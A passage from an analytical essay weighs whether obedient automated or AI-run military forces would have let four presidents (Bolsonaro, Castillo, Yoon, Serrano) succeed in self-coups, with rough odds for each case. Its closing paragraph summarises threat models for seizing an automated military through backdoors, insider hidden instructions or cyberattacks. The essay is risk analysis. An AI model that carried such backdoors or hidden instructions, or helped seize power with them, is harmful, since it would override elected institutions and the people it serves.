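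The most generous assumption for Bolsonaro is that he would have had that personal loyalty. If he then had an 80% chance of signing and a 50% chance of lasting a year after signing, his overall chance would have been 40%. The 50% figure is mostly a guess. It has to allow for a Congress whose speaker had already accepted the result, foreign governments that had recognised Lula, and about 60 million people who had voted for Lula. If a fully obedient force could have outlasted all of them, the verdict would become "probably changed".

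### Peru: machines without a plan

At Level 2, the commanders who rejected Castillo's decree would also have controlled the machines, and nothing in the two hours his attempt lasted suggests that he could have bypassed them.

At most, Level 2 might have changed what happened to Castillo himself. His own police escort arrested him by taking a detour on a police general's orders. A driverless car would have followed those orders only if somebody had given the general control of it. But Castillo would still have reached the Mexican embassy as a former president, whatever he meant to do there, because Congress had already voted to remove him.

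Yoon's later conduct shows that protection of that kind does little for an attempt that has already failed. He used presidential security agents to block his arrest. This was one of the charges behind the seven-year sentence that the Supreme Court upheld in July 2026, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*. The agents delayed his arrest but did not restore the powers he had lost.

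Level 3 is much harder to judge. An obedient force could probably have prevented the vote at about 13:00, since removal passed with only 14 votes to spare. But Castillo had prepared very little besides a speech, and he seems to have had few orders ready for machines to carry out, even if he had bought them in advance.

If the force included only robots, Castillo would still have had to decide what to do with the ministries, the courts and the next morning's protests, with several of his ministers gone. If it also included AI that can draft regulations and run a staff, as Davidson and colleagues assume, it could have done some of the missing preparation within hours, but it could not have given him the allies that Fujimori had in 1992.

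Castillo might have had around a one in three chance of lasting a year with a Level 3 force. The estimate isn't lower mainly because 44% of Peruvians agreed with his attempt to dissolve Congress.

### Guatemala: a week of obedience was not enough

Serrano's guards obeyed him for a week, so he already had what Level 2 would have given the other presidents. Robots at the gates would have freed some of those guards for other work, but they would not have replaced the lost aid.

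The machines might even have made Serrano more vulnerable to foreign pressure. A modern Guatemalan fleet would almost certainly have come from abroad and needed imported parts, software updates and trained technicians, so sanctions could have gradually weakened it in a way they could not weaken conscripts with rifles. That might have taken months, depending on the army's stocks. Serrano did not have that long once the army had lost patience, so Level 2 leaves the outcome unchanged.

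At Level 3, Serrano would not have needed an army that could lose patience with him. He said on television on 31 May that he would not resign, and with a force that obeyed only him he could have kept his word. The electoral tribunal would still have refused to hold his vote, exporters would still have faced the loss of their markets, and the aid would still have been missing. These pressures hurt a government slowly. They brought Serrano down within a week because they first turned the generals against him, and a Level 3 force would have replaced the generals.

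The Level 3 verdict therefore depends more on the assumption about time in Guatemala than in the other cases. If the test were one month instead of one year, Serrano's outcome would probably have changed. Over a year, the loss of credit in a small export economy might have forced him out or into a deal, but rulers of many poor countries have survived worse, so "less certain" covers a wide range here.

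A one-month test would raise the other Level 3 verdicts too, and Brazil and Peru might both reach "probably changed". The Level 2 verdicts would change much less. Those for Brazil, Peru and Guatemala would stay the same because the commanders who refused or withdrew would still control the machines.

### If the president is willing to kill

All the verdicts so far are based on the assumption that the president wants to avoid killing lawmakers or large numbers of protesters. Dropping that assumption matters most in Seoul, where reluctance to hurt people greatly limited what the troops would do.

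According to Lawfare, prosecutors say Yoon told the military to break into the building and open fire if necessary, which he denies. If armed Level 2 machines had been there and their operators had been ready to use them, the chance of stopping the vote might have risen to 80%. For a different outcome to be more likely than not, Yoon would also have needed a better than 62% chance of surviving the following year, about three times the estimate for a successful night without killings.

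A massacre could have either raised or lowered Yoon's chance of surviving, so the Level 2 verdict stays at "less certain". South Korea's history offers some support for the idea that it would have helped him. Chun Doo-hwan's forces brutally suppressed the Gwangju uprising in 1980, and Chun stayed in power until 1988. But Chun had first spent months taking control of the army, and South Korea had hardly any experience of democracy to defend. Yoon would have been killing elected politicians on live television in a country that had put Chun on trial.

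The operators might not have been ready, either. Lawfare points out that soldiers must obey orders unless they are patently illegal, and that ordinary soldiers could not have known that night that Yoon's declaration fell short of the legal requirements. An order to guard a door could have looked lawful, while an order to shoot members of parliament would have been much easier to recognise as a crime. A president who turns to lethal force therefore gives his remaining operators a clearer reason to refuse.

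Lethal force at Level 2 changes little in the other three countries. Bolsonaro's circle already had soldiers prepared to take part in an operation against Moraes, but still lacked the army's support. Peru's armed forces killed protesters a week after rejecting Castillo, so they had objected to him, not to using lethal force. Guatemala's army had already killed people on an enormous scale, and it withdrew its support because the coup was doing it too much harm.

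### If the machines answer to the service chiefs

A Level 3 force that obeys the heads of the army, navy and air force is not fully Level 3, because a few people still stand between the president and the force. This arrangement is more likely than a force that obeys the president personally, and it would have given each of the four presidents a worse chance of success.

In Peru, more automation would not have changed the outcome. The chief of the Joint Command had reportedly told the service heads the day before that there were no orders except his, and machines would have made that easier to enforce. In Guatemala, Serrano would have depended on García Samayoa as he did in 1993, and would still have fallen when the minister changed sides.

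South Korea would drop from "probably changed" to "less certain." Kwak and Lee Jin-woo both relayed at least part of what Yoon wanted, and officers below them then raised doubts. If machines had replaced those officers, Lee might have learned only from a status report, if at all, that even getting in was hard. Kwak says he stopped the operation himself, and if he did, his machines would have stopped too. But Yoon would have needed only one of the two commanders to continue.

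Brazil is the most awkward case because its commanders disagreed. The navy's commander, Almir Garnier, had signalled support for the plan, according to testimony reported by Brasil de Fato (2024). He would have needed sailors and marines willing to act against the army, whereas machines would have let him offer Bolsonaro a force that his subordinates could not withhold.

Freire Gomes would have gained the same freedom. According to Congresso em Foco, Baptista says the general warned Bolsonaro that he might have to arrest him. With an obedient machine force, Freire Gomes could have done so without relying on soldiers to arrest their own commander-in-chief. Because the army was much larger than the navy, most likely Bolsonaro would still have backed down and Lula would still have taken office. But the chance of armed forces fighting each other in Brasília would have been higher than in 2022.

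Someone outside the government might also have taken control of the automated forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, backdoors, hidden instructions from insiders and cyberattacks by foreign enemies, alongside self-coups, as ways to seize an automated military. It notes that a successful cyberattack would give the attacker the military's weapons as well as disabling the defence. This risk would have been most serious for Yoon, who would have been relying on machines to hold his own capital while North Korea had strong reason to try to hack them.
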